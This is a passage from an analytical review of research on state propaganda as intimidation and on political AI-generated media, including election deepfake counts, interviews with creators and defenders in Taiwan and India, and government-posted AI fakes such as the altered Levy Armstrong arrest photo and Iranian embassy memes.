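The smaller estimate from the larger dataset is probably the better guide, though the two analyses may differ in other ways. Neither has anything like the Tibetan and Xinjiang anniversaries to separate cause from effect. The comparison understates the effect of praise if governments print more of it when they fear unrest, but overstates it if they also put more police on the streets on those days. Huang welcomes the use of real protests but finds it a little surprising that newspaper praise could have an effect by the next day.

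According to *The Politics of Pro-regime Propaganda* (Carter and Carter, 2023), state newspapers in autocracies where elections still limit the ruler cover the government about as favourably as Fox News covers Republicans. Where nothing limits the ruler, coverage is roughly four times as positive. An average across both kinds of country could therefore reflect both readers persuaded by moderate praise and readers intimidated by extravagant praise.

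Even within China, praise and threats are hard to separate, because the *Workers' Daily* printed more of both at roughly the same times. If praise also rose around the separatist anniversaries, it could account for part of the effect that the researchers attribute to threats.

### Telling Beijing about Xinjiang

A government can also frighten one group by publicising what it does to another. China has detained vast numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. Baggott Carter and Carter (2024), in *Broadcasting Out-Group Repression to the In-Group*, examined a million articles from six state newspapers. They report that the newspapers publicise this repression to educated city-dwellers on each anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, which ended protests that about a tenth of Beijing's residents had joined.

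The researchers then tested the effect in a survey experiment during the June 2020 anniversary. Propaganda about Uyghurs made politically engaged members of the urban elite less willing to protest, because they feared repression. To reduce the risk that people would hide their views, the survey used a *list experiment*. One group counts how many statements on a short list apply to them, without saying which, and another group does the same with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the average counts shows how many people accept the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit to it individually. Respondents hiding their views is therefore a less likely explanation for this result than for those of most earlier surveys on protest.

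The newspaper evidence is weaker. Huang notes that most Han Chinese, the country's ethnic majority, have little sympathy for Uyghur separatism, so they may find coverage of "stability" in Xinjiang reassuring. He also points out that *People's Daily* coverage of Xinjiang rose above its normal level around the Tiananmen anniversary in only half of the years since ethnic violence broke out in the region in 2009. Coverage also spiked at the 2009 anniversary, a month before that violence. The survey suggests that such coverage can frighten some readers, but it does not show that editors publish it for that purpose.

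These stories report real repression, so readers can learn from them what the state is willing to do, which they cannot learn from a known fake alone.

Rulers may threaten some groups more directly than others. *Threatening Citizens with Repression* (2023), another chapter of the book, finds that Paul Biya's government in Cameroon issues threats in English but not in French. Biya's supporters are mainly French speakers, and the English-speaking minority is largely excluded from power. China's government is likewise far more likely to issue explicit threats in the *Xinjiang Daily*, which targets Uyghurs. Analysts who looked only at propaganda aimed at the majority would underestimate how threatening these governments are.

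### Does the content matter?

If propaganda works only by showing that the state can impose it, a government has little reason to care about its content. *Why It Matters What Autocrats Say* (Boussalis, Dukalskis and Gerschewski, 2022) tested this idea on nearly 135,000 articles published by North Korean state media between 1997 and 2018. It found that the content changed systematically after Kim Jong Un succeeded his father, Kim Jong Il. The new emphasis was on national accomplishments and the Kim personality cult, according to a summary by ECNK (2023), a centre for North Korean studies at the University of Vienna.

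The change is good evidence that North Korean officials thought the content mattered. It is much weaker evidence of how the content affected readers, because the archive does not record anyone's reactions. Signalling could explain some of the change, because a new and untested leader has more need to show strength than an established one, and a personality cult is a standard way to do so. Editors might also have rewritten their copy mainly to please a new boss.

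This question is harder to answer for newer propaganda. *How Authoritarian States Use Short-Video Propaganda to Signal Coercive and Administrative Capacities*, presented at a conference in April 2026, covers 48,902 police videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers used machine-learning models to sort the videos by how they present the police, then related the results to place, politically sensitive dates and viewers' engagement. This design can show whether police forces display more force around sensitive dates, as the newspapers do. But likes and comments cannot show whether viewers became afraid or whether anyone stayed away from a protest.

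Police videos may be meant to win people over rather than frighten them. The Wilson Center's *New Propaganda*, a report on Douyin videos made by China's security forces, argues that the videos are more persuasive than traditional propaganda and often entertaining. A video of officers in training could therefore appeal to some viewers even if it warns others.

### Threats that wear out

In Carter and Carter's theory, governments limit their use of threats for three reasons. Threats damage the credibility of a newspaper that wants readers to think the government cares about them. They can also backfire by showing that the government is worried about a particular grievance or date. On 26 April 1989, the *People's Daily* warned that there would be "no peace" unless student protesters in Beijing disbanded, and tens of thousands of people joined them the next day. Repeated threats may also lose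 their force. In psychology experiments, people who have watched violent media show a weaker physical reaction to violence they see later.

China's government seems to take these risks seriously. It tries to erase most anniversaries of failed pro-democracy movements from public memory (Carter and Carter 2023, *Memory and Forgetting*) and reserves its threats mainly for separatist anniversaries and major political events. Tiananmen is the exception, because the government knows people will not forget it.

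However, the evidence that repeated threats lose their force is indirect, because it comes from research on violent entertainment, and watching a violent film is unlike learning that the police may arrest you. The *Workers' Daily* estimates can't be used to test the idea, since they assume that each extra reference has the same effect. Wedeen's account of Syria, where people heard the same praise of Assad for years, suggests that repeated messages can keep their force.

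If threats do wear out, mass production is a poor way to intimidate the public. In the cross-country data, the effect of praise halves within days, so a government would need to repeat its messages constantly, but the repetition may lead people to ignore them. If each new message had nine-tenths of the force of the one before, the tenth would have less than 40% of the force of the first. Generative AI makes the tenth message almost free but doesn't make it more frightening, as an arrest might.

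Propaganda was already plentiful before generative AI became widely available. Between June 2020 and June 2021, more than 18,000 accounts run by Chinese government and Party bodies posted over 5 million videos on Douyin, or about 280 per account, according to *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a research summary from Stanford University's SCCEI. Making propaganda more entertaining doesn't necessarily hold an audience. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu studied seven million posts from 96 state-owned media accounts and ran two large experiments. They concluded that propaganda presented as entertainment leads people to disengage.

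Disengagement may suit a government. In a review of research on authoritarian control of information, Talgatova (2026) counts producing and steering information as forms of control, alongside restricting access to it. A flood of trivial videos could bury news of a strike without deceiving or frightening anyone, and a threat model that covered only deception and intimidation would miss this tactic.

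## Interviews and incident counts of political synthetic media

To learn how campaigns, governments and trolls already use AI for disinformation, some researchers have interviewed people who make political synthetic media or try to counter it, and others have compiled lists of incidents. The interviews are good at revealing motives. The lists supply numbers, but nearly all of them start from incidents that journalists and fact-checkers noticed. State newspaper archives are of little help because most of their articles predate generative AI.

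### What people in Taiwan and India described

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp and colleagues recorded 64 hours of interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. They chose these places because both face heavy online propaganda, have varied groups working against it and held national elections in 2024. The fieldwork in Taiwan ran from 20 December 2023 to 19 January 2024, spanning the 13 January election. The team then spent three weeks in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai in June 2024, just after voting ended.

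The researchers began with people whom experts or earlier research had identified, then asked them to suggest others, stopping when new interviews added little. In Taiwan they sought only "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists, civic technologists and security specialists. In India they also interviewed "creators", including political consultants, influencers and advertisers. This approach is good for discovering kinds of use that nobody had listed before, but poor for learning how common each kind is, because people tend to recommend others in their own circles.

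The team reviewed every use of generative AI that came up and every time a participant said "deepfake". They then sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the AI use was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | "Soft fakes", such as a clone of a candidate's voice singing a song | "Auth fakes", which the candidate authorises, such as a speech dubbed into other languages |
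| **Derogatory** | "Deep roasts", such as a TikTok filter that gives users the face of an angry, scolding presidential candidate | "Deep fakes", such as a real speech altered to include controversial statements |

Creators sometimes made the use of AI obvious with a label or watermark, but more often it was obvious because the picture looked cartoonish or too perfect to be real. The researchers use "deepfake" only for hostile media that hides its use of AI, which is narrower than the usual definition. Their table has no natural place for a forged celebrity endorsement, which flatters the candidate but hides its origin and lacks the celebrity's permission.

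Some visible fakes also fit the taxonomy badly. The "KING TRUMP" jet video glorifies the president and degrades the protesters, so it is both promotional and derogatory. "Chipocalypse Now" would fall in the same cell as the TikTok filter, although it threatened a city and the filter made fun of a politician. The taxonomy separates deceptive portrayals from the rest but has no way to mark portrayals that frighten people.

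Participants also described uses that did not portray candidates. In "AIPasta", AI rewords a message many times so that the copies look like the opinions of separate people. "Precision propaganda" tailors a video to traits of its audience, such as caste and occupation. "AI slop" is cheap and often absurd filler.

### Why creators made the AI obvious

The first reasons Indian creators gave for caution were legal. A fake that misrepresents someone can lead to defamation charges, and an influencer who had been arrested described taking more care over facts afterwards. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI start-up, told Daepp and colleagues that every news outlet covered a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna and that the prime minister called for a ban. Jadoun thought the business was finished and stopped making such content for a while. Later, Jadoun and other technologists published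 a pledge to be open about their use of AI, and Jadoun put a visible watermark on new work.

Reputation mattered as well. Balram Vishwakarma, who had built a marketing firm on the success of an Instagram page, said clients would disappear if they caught the page doing something shady.

Creators also thought obvious AI use did them little harm. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav made an image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish so viewers would know it was artificial. People who understood the image's story, Shrivastav said, "do not care whether the image is real". This is a creator's opinion of their own work, and the researchers did not test it on viewers.

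These explanations deserve some caution because an influencer has good reason not to tell a researcher about successful frauds. Several founders of AI start-ups said they had turned down "unethical" requests for legal reasons, but less scrupulous suppliers may have accepted such work.

The restraints also apply mainly to people with a reputation to protect. An anonymous troll account can change its handle, and Indian courts can do little to an operator abroad. Daepp and colleagues use this to explain why sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements spread widely while political deepfakes stayed fairly rare. Scammers are already breaking the law, and operators of "nudifying" tools work where the law is unclear or unenforced.

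### How much the word "deepfake" explains

The researchers argue that the word "deepfake" has *discursive power*, meaning that it frames the problem in a way that influences who gets to solve it and how. Defenders in both places had prepared for hostile, deceptive portrayals of candidates but saw few compared with other uses of AI. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher said that people in India had ended up using deepfakes only for voter outreach and political memes.

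The interviews are good evidence of the mismatch between what defenders expected and what they experienced. They are weaker evidence that the word contributed to it, since defenders could have prepared for deceptive fakes simply because earlier ones had alarmed them. In 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the US stock market.

A defender could also reply that the preparations worked, since Daepp and colleagues themselves say they helped to limit hostile deepfakes. If so, deepfakes were few partly because of the priority that critics complain about, and moving resources elsewhere might lead to more of them. The researchers put more weight on law, reputation and social context, but the interviews cannot separate the effects of these from the effects of fact-checkers' training sessions and detection units.

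### Persuasion and distortion instead of intimidation

The researchers describe persuasion and *distortion*, rather than deception, as the main motives. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people to see a candidate a certain way. Defenders in Taiwan worried most about distortion, which means making some stories look more popular than they are and drowning out others.

One case of distortion followed a government alert about a Chinese satellite. The alert's English version mistakenly called the satellite a missile. Many reworded AI posts followed, aimed at shaping how people understood the event. Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, compared this tactic to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until real visitors can't get in. Each post may be accurate, but together they give the false impression that many separate people wrote them. Distortion therefore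 still involves some deception, though not the kind that deepfake detectors are designed to catch.

The study is therefore evidence against threat models centred on deception, but it does not show that those models neglect intimidation. The researchers do not include intimidation among the motives they attribute to threat actors, and touch on it only in passing, as when they mention Indian blackmailers who use sexual images, or a Taiwanese YouTuber whom police arrested in 2021 for selling pornographic deepfakes of politicians and other public figures.

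That absence is weak evidence that intimidation was rare. Nearly all the participants were experts or elites, and the researchers say that the audiences and targets of this content still need study. A political consultant may not know that a local candidate has received threatening images, and is unlikely to volunteer having sent them. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so its account of motives there comes from people on the other side.

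A larger set of interviews suggests that the results from two democracies may not apply elsewhere. Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026), in *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, interviewed 93 people about how political elites use generative AI in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. They found that local political, economic and social conditions influenced adoption of the technology more than its capabilities did. Elites added AI to the methods they already used, which included bots, voice clones, deepfakes and "cheapfakes" (media altered with simple editing).

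If elites mostly use AI to extend old habits, a government that already threatens its opponents will probably use AI to do so, while a party that wins votes with songs will probably use it to make more songs. Beacken and colleagues argue that the tactics of digital authoritarianism are spreading into partly democratic countries. But their main finding is about why elites adopt AI, and it doesn't show how often they use it to intimidate people.

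### The 2024 election counts

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case that *Wired* magazine listed from elections worldwide in 2024. They found that in 39 of the 78 cases, AI had not been used to make viewers believe outright false information. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Excluding these, 35 of 74 cases, or 47%, were deceptive.

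In 19 of the 39 cases in the non-deceptive half, candidates or their supporters apparently just wanted better campaign material. The rest included parodies, chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who spoke to voters through a clone of his own voice. In Venezuela, journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government retaliation, so synthetic media there protected people from intimidation. The 39 cases therefore can't all be counted as visible fakes, still less as coercive uses. Kapoor and Narayanan treated sexual images made without consent as a separate problem, so their review left out one of the main forms of harassment.

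They also estimated that making any of the deceptive items without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They cite the News Literacy Project, a US education group, which found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in misinformation about the 2024 US election. This lowers the importance of AI but not of deception, because a voter who believes a slowed-down recording of Kamala Harris has been fooled as much as one who believes a cloned voice.

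The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, searched media reports from all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), found 215 incidents of generative AI use, with at least one in 80% of those countries. Political candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. About 69% had a harmful role in the election, according to the descriptions IPIE recorded.

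"Harmful" in that last figure could cover a forged speech, a sexual smear or a threat. IPIE (2025) also used the word "portrayed" when it announced the result, so the figure partly reflects how reporters wrote about each case. Even so, *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, published by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes all 215 incidents as "AI-generated deepfake electoral disinformation", although the count covers every reported political use of generative AI, deceptive or not. This is an example of the effect that Daepp and colleagues attribute to the word "deepfake".

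### Databases that could separate fear from deception

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which researchers at Purdue University started in June 2023, has better categories for this question than any of the counts above. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, explain that coders record whether the person sharing an item presented it as real or fake, whether it has a label or visible flaws, and its apparent goals. These goals can include political interference, damage to a reputation, emotional and psychological harm, satire, entertainment and education. An item can have several, so coders could mark an obvious fake as both satire and psychological harm.

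The 2024 paper sets out these categories but doesn't report how many items fall into each. Walker and colleagues also acknowledge that judging a stranger's goal from a post takes guesswork. The collection began with images and video, mostly from the United States and in English. The researchers left out audio partly because people tend to believe what they see, so visual fakes arguably do the most damage to trust. This expectation about deception helped keep threatening voice messages out of the database.

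Daniel Schiff, one of its founders, later told PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, that deepfakes in the 2024 US election had seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus". This is a third kind of harm, because a clip can make supporters angrier at the other side without fooling or frightening them.

Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, combined items from the Purdue database with others from fact-checkers and from Google Alerts for the word "deepfake". The resulting dataset has 231 images, videos and audio clips from May to December 2024. Each item had to show or refer to a political figure, whether or not it could fool anyone. Donald Trump appeared in 48% of the items and Kamala Harris in 34%.

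Six days of the campaign in August 2024 account for 149 of the 231 items, or 65%. The researchers connect this spike to that month's Democratic convention. The spike could also come from how the items were found, since a few news stories that each gathered dozens of images from one week would produce the same pattern.

In *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) combined two trackers of the 2024 elections and sorted the uses of AI into informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. They use these types to discuss whether the communicator is authentic and whether the content is correct. Neither question would identify a threat, because a president who posts a menacing cartoon from his own account is an authentic communicator, and a threat is not correct or incorrect in the way a news report is.

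### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recent counts include much more AI content, but they are little help in understanding how it affects people. Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, collected 1,294 fact-checks of AI content in at least ten languages. The annual number rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025, with 205 in the first months of 2026, according to *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026). Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's founder, said that fact-checkers label the vast majority of the content they analyse false or misleading. That is almost inevitable, because fact-checkers choose items that make doubtful claims and have no reason to check, for example, a picture of a politician as a cartoon villain.

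The Wesleyan Media Project's count of US political ads avoids this problem because its staff look for AI in ads whether or not the ads are false. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed at least 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by early September, up from 33 in May. Most of the 220 ads counted by October came from Republican campaigns and placed Democratic opponents in fictional scenes, according to Walker's article for the news site Truthout, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026).

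In the September list, 69% of the ads had no notice about AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), who help direct the project, blame a patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. The 69% doesn't measure how many ads were deceptive, because an ad with a talking animal is obviously synthetic without a notice, and some viewers miss the notice on a lifelike ad.

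Ads about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, show how hard it would be to classify incidents. According to PolitiFact, a group called Citizens for Sanity released six ads with AI content that mocked Talarico. In one, a lifelike Talarico declares that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past. Some viewers will take the absurd scene as a joke, while others may believe that Talarico said something similar, so a single label of "deceptive" or "visible" would be wrong for one of these groups.

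| Count | Items | How items get in | Closest figure to a deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024 | 78 | *Wired*'s list of AI use in elections | 50% had deceptive intent (47% without scams) |
| IPIE, 2025 | 215 | Media reports from 50 countries | 69% described as harmful |
| Postiglione and colleagues, 2026 | 231 | Purdue database, fact-checkers, alerts for "deepfake" | None; the analysis covers timing, targets and engagement |
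| Lupa, 2026 | 1,294 | Published fact-checks | "Vast majority" false or misleading |
| Wesleyan Media Project, September 2026 | 164 | AI notices, news reports, staff monitoring | 69% had no AI notice |

The two 69% figures are unrelated, since one describes how people characterised an incident and the other whether an ad carried a notice. Only the Knight figure comes close to measuring deception, and none of these figures gives a share for harassment or intimidation. *Harmful Hallucinations*, a Canadian report by McKay, Tenove and colleagues (2024), names harassment of candidates as a threat to elections alongside deception, but it gives no count either.

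### Fakes that nobody detects

The main objection to using these counts against deception-centred threat models is that a fake that fools everyone is never counted. Journalists can list a bad forgery, a labelled cartoon or an exposed fraud, but if a forged recording convinced everyone, they would report it as genuine. On this view, the counts make deception look rarer than it is and miss the cases that defenders fear most.

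Uneven detection could greatly distort the Knight figures. If trackers noticed every non-deceptive use but only a quarter of the deceptive ones, the true numbers would be 39 non-deceptive and 140 deceptive uses, making 78% deceptive instead of 47%. If they instead caught every deceptive use but only a quarter of the non-deceptive ones, such as jokes, dubbed speeches and campaign songs, only 18% would be deceptive. Nobody knows the real catch rates, so the share of deceptive uses in a list built from news reports is compatible with almost any true share.

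There are reasons to doubt that many important fakes of famous people go undetected. Someone who appears in a forged video can deny it, as Catherine Connolly could with the fake RTÉ bulletin, and a fake that reaches enough voters to change a national election also reaches journalists. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognised a fake video of a US politician backing a Taiwanese party without software. Chiu told Daepp and colleagues that a real statement of that kind would have been in newspapers around the world.

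This reasoning is weaker for a town council candidate, a recording of a private conversation, or a clip that circulates only in closed messaging groups. It is weakest for text, since creators use AIPasta so that people and software will not notice it. Taiwan's National Security Bureau reportedly found more than 500,000 AI-made or manipulated posts linked to China in early 2025, according to Wang in *Generative Propaganda Explained*. A worldwide list for a whole year has only 215 entries, but it counts incidents rather than posts, and one campaign can contain thousands of posts.

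The objection could also explain away any result, since finding few fakes that deceive people could be taken as a sign that the undiscovered ones are very good. Supporting it fairly requires evidence that doesn't depend on viewers noticing fakes. AI companies have some because they can see what people ask their models to make, and their investigations of influence operations have found little sign that the material spread widely. But they can't see what people make with models running on the users' own computers. Some Indian technologists said they used such models to get round companies' restrictions.

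### Effects that push the other way

Several of the lists select for deceptive cases. Fact-checkers look for false claims, and an alert for the word "deepfake" finds articles whose writers already saw the media as deepfakes. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, cites misinformation and voter deception as the grounds for its inclusion. An obvious fake would have to cause some other harm to qualify, and that harm is often harder to document. Ordinary memes are also undercounted, because there are too many to track and they rarely make the news.

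Deletion has a less predictable effect. Postiglione and colleagues first gathered 414 items, then dropped 59 that were no longer online. Another 45 of the final 231 disappeared before the team could measure likes and shares. Some users deleted or hid their own posts, and moderators removed others. If moderators act mostly against convincing fakes and graphic abuse, a dataset that needs live links will lose both.

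Most of the likely errors in counting coercive uses would make the counts too low. *Charting the Landscape of Nefarious Uses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that most documented cases of AI interference in elections come from democracies or near-democracies, and that censorship and closed media make authoritarian governments' uses hard to measure. Theories of intimidation by propaganda apply best to authoritarian countries. People who receive threatening or sexual images may also keep quiet, out of shame or because publicity would spread the images further.

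Incident trackers may count public threats by famous or powerful people well while missing almost all private ones. A president's menacing video, for example, gets so much coverage that it will probably appear in every tracker.

The DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative*, a tracker run by a German foreign policy institute, defends its reliance on press coverage by saying that the incidents the media report are arguably the most impactful. That is reasonable for a forged bulletin, which needs a large audience to change a vote, but less so for intimidation. A fake image sent privately to a local candidate, with a note naming her children's school, can frighten her even if nobody else sees it.

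## Cases of governments publishing visible fakes

AI cartoons that governments post on their own accounts leave better evidence than private threats, because the cartoons are public, reporters ask officials to explain them, and pollsters sometimes measure how people react. Since early 2025, the White House, Iranian embassies and admirers of African military rulers have produced a lot of this material.

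The four main explanations for why governments publish visible fakes are that the fakes might frighten opponents, test officials' loyalty, entertain supporters, or change people's opinions. Officials' own accounts rarely settle which explanation is right, because an official who wanted to scare protesters would have good reason to call the post a joke. The table lists observations that would help to tell the four explanations apart.

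| Reading | Whose reaction matters | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidation | Opponents and targeted groups | They report fear, or speak and protest less | They see the fake and become more defiant |
| Loyalty test | Officials and allies | The leader presses them to share or defend the fake, and refusal costs them something | Allies criticise it freely, or the leader withdraws it |
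| Entertainment | Supporters | They share it and find it funny, but nobody's opinions change | They dislike it |
| Persuasion | Undecided or foreign viewers | Their opinions move towards the message | Many people watch, but opinions stay the same |

### The president's cartoons

Tuquero counted 36 posts that used AI on Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration and 23 October 2025. Of those, 21 glorified Trump or his administration and 12 degraded opponents. The output later grew. *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy* (Boak, 2026) describes a video and an image that Trump and the White House posted over the Labor Day weekend of 2026. The video shows Trump as a superhero who builds a border wall and factories with a magic ring. The image shows him in a hockey uniform, looming over a cowering Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister.

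Hardly any adult could mistake these fakes for real events. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy programme MediaWise, told Deutsche Welle that such content is meant to push a political message and is "not designed to deceive the viewer" (quoted in Index on Censorship, 2025).

Officials have mostly described the posts as fun. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said he likes to share memes. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, called the jet video satire that makes a point. Trump said that somebody had made an image of him as pope "in fun" and that he had nothing to do with it.

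Polling partly supports the entertainment reading. YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Republicans called the jet video funny, but they split almost evenly on whether Trump should have posted it, with 42% approving and 43% disapproving. Democrats were also more likely to have seen the video before the survey, at half compared with 30% of Republicans.

That pattern is compatible with intimidation, because the people the video insulted were the most likely to see it. But YouGov published no results on fear or willingness to protest. The closest experimental evidence, a 2020 test of Trump photographs in the United States, suggests that displays of power make his opponents more willing to protest.

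There is little sign that the memes persuade people to support Trump. In a poll that Boak cites, 33% of US adults approved of his performance in July 2026, and the share who strongly approved had fallen from 22% early in the term to 15%. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the memes, because there was also a war with Iran and petrol cost over $4 a gallon during the same period. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, told Boak that the posts can energise Trump's base but will not win over the voters who decide elections.

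An image that Trump's account posted in April 2026 is the best available case for examining the idea that leaders publish visible fakes to test their allies' loyalty. It showed Trump in white and red robes, with light coming from one hand and the other resting on a sick man's forehead. It would have been a strong test of which allies would defend anything, since many of them are devout Christians. But the account deleted the image the next morning, and Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor.

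Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 80% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 also reacted negatively to the image. New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* reports that an administration official told The Washington Post the image was "sacrilegious at best", and that the conservative commentator Megan Basham publicly urged the president to ask for forgiveness.

The image looks more like a misjudged joke than a loyalty test, although the evidence is weak. Voters face no penalty for disloyalty in a private survey, and a reporter protected the critical official's name. A staff member's account of being ordered to share the image, or punished for refusing, would be much stronger evidence.

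The poll shows that supporters could dislike the fake and still approve of its publisher. About nine in ten white evangelical Protestants disliked the Jesus image, but roughly seven in ten approved of Trump's overall performance.

### Fakes about people the government can arrest

A visible fake is more plausibly intimidation when its publisher controls the police and it shows what the police might do. On 20 July 2025 Trump posted an AI video in which law enforcement agents drag and handcuff former president Barack Obama while Trump watches and smiles. About an hour later his account shared an image of men in suits standing in handcuffs in front of the Capitol.

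Few viewers could have believed that agents had really arrested Obama. But they could reasonably have taken the video as a sign of what the president would like to happen, and he oversees the federal prosecutors who could attempt it. The people with most reason to worry were probably lesser-known opponents without a former president's protection. However, only 15% of Americans had seen the video when YouGov asked in October 2025. Republicans liked it better than the jet video, with 48% approving of the post and 38% disapproving, which is also consistent with viewers treating it as entertainment.

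Some of these posts target whole groups, such as the White House's AI cartoons of immigrants being arrested and deported. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) cites a report in The Independent that the White House's official account published a Pixar-style AI meme targeting Somalis around New Year 2026, after claims of fraud at daycare centres in Minnesota. Later in January, an immigration officer shot dead Renee Good in Minneapolis, and protests spread across the area.

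A Somali family in Minneapolis therefore had much better grounds for fear than a "No Kings" marcher watching the jet video. National polls would not detect that fear, because Somali Americans make up a tiny share of any national sample. To test whether the meme intimidated people, researchers would need to ask members of the targeted community whether they had changed what they say in public or where they go, and whether the meme or the arrests caused the change.

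### The altered arrest photograph

The White House's most disputed fake came from the same protests and was not visibly fake. On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a demonstration that had interrupted a service at a church in St Paul. An official of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, was apparently a pastor there. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral.

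About 30 minutes later the White House posted the same photograph with tears running down her face and a caption calling her a "far-left agitator". Vice President JD Vance reposted it, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told CBS News that someone had probably used AI to edit the photograph.

The picture carried no watermark or notice, and the change was noticeable only beside the original, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. Google's detection tool first indicated that Google's own AI had altered the picture, but in a later test it classified the picture as authentic, according to The Intercept (2026). Comparison with Noem's post confirmed that the picture had been altered.

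Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, responded to critics with "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." By mentioning enforcement and memes together, Dorr came closer than the other officials to linking the pictures with real force. But the White House had been using "The memes will continue" as a catchphrase since July 2025, so his reply may have been only a taunt.

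Calling the picture a meme implies that viewers were supposed to know it was fake. In Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), an Associated Press story, David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said the label seemed to be an attempt to pass the picture off as a joke, like the earlier cartoons. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, argued in the same story that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise it as a meme at once, while their grandparents might think it was real and ask about it. If Henry is right, the picture was a visible fake to some viewers but could have deceived others.

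The picture's most obvious harm came from deceiving people. Anyone who believed it would think that Levy Armstrong, a prominent activist, had broken down when agents took her away. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, complained that it would prejudice potential jurors, which could happen only if they believed it. The right remedy for this harm was accurate information. Her husband had filmed more than seven minutes of the arrest, and she does not appear to cry in the video.

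The picture could also have frightened other protesters. Those who believed it might conclude that arrest breaks even experienced activists, while those who knew it was fake might conclude that the government will humiliate anyone it arrests and does not care about being caught. The second reaction fits Huang's idea of propaganda as a show of strength. Noem's account had posted the original half an hour earlier, so the fake was very likely to be exposed, but poor coordination between two government offices would explain posting it anyway just as well.

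Levy Armstrong was not silenced. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that she recorded a message from jail the next morning, saying that the government was persecuting her and others for speaking out. But her response is weak evidence of how a frightened first-time protester would react, because she used to lead the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The arrest was also far more threatening than the picture. To measure the picture's separate effect, researchers would have to show some people the arrest with the true photograph and others the arrest with the altered one, then ask both groups how willing they are to protest.

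### Iran's toy bricks and embassy jokes

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iranian diplomats began posting jokes, memes and obviously AI-generated videos on X. In *Iran’s diplomats launch a meme war*, Sikora and Bodnar (2026) studied about 150 official accounts, comparing the first 50 days of the war with the 50 days before it. They did the study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation.

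| | 50 days before the war | First 50 days of the war | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 | 3.8 times |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million | 16 times |
| Likes | 660,000 | 22 million | 33 times |
| Comments | 191,000 | 870,000 | 4.6 times |

The figure of about 900 million views, which became the standard measure of the campaign's success, covers every post by these accounts, including plain text, so it does not show how many views AI propaganda received. One of the most successful jokes needed no AI. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys", which had 6.9 million views. The accounts posted nearly four times as often as before, and their posts drew on average a little over four times as many views.

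Any government at war would have gained some of that extra attention. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain such large gains, but they did not compare Iran's accounts with those of other countries at war.

ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) found a smaller total over a longer period, with nearly 600 million views for 98 embassy and consulate accounts between 28 February and 10 May. ISD's total is probably higher because its list also included politicians with large followings, such as the foreign minister and the speaker of parliament.

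The most-viewed embassy post in the ISD study, with 24.1 million views, was an AI video in which Jesus strikes Trump and sends him into a pit of fire. The embassy in Tajikistan posted it after Trump shared his Jesus image. According to *Slopaganda*, a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) Spotlight report, a voice-over told Trump that his reckoning had come.

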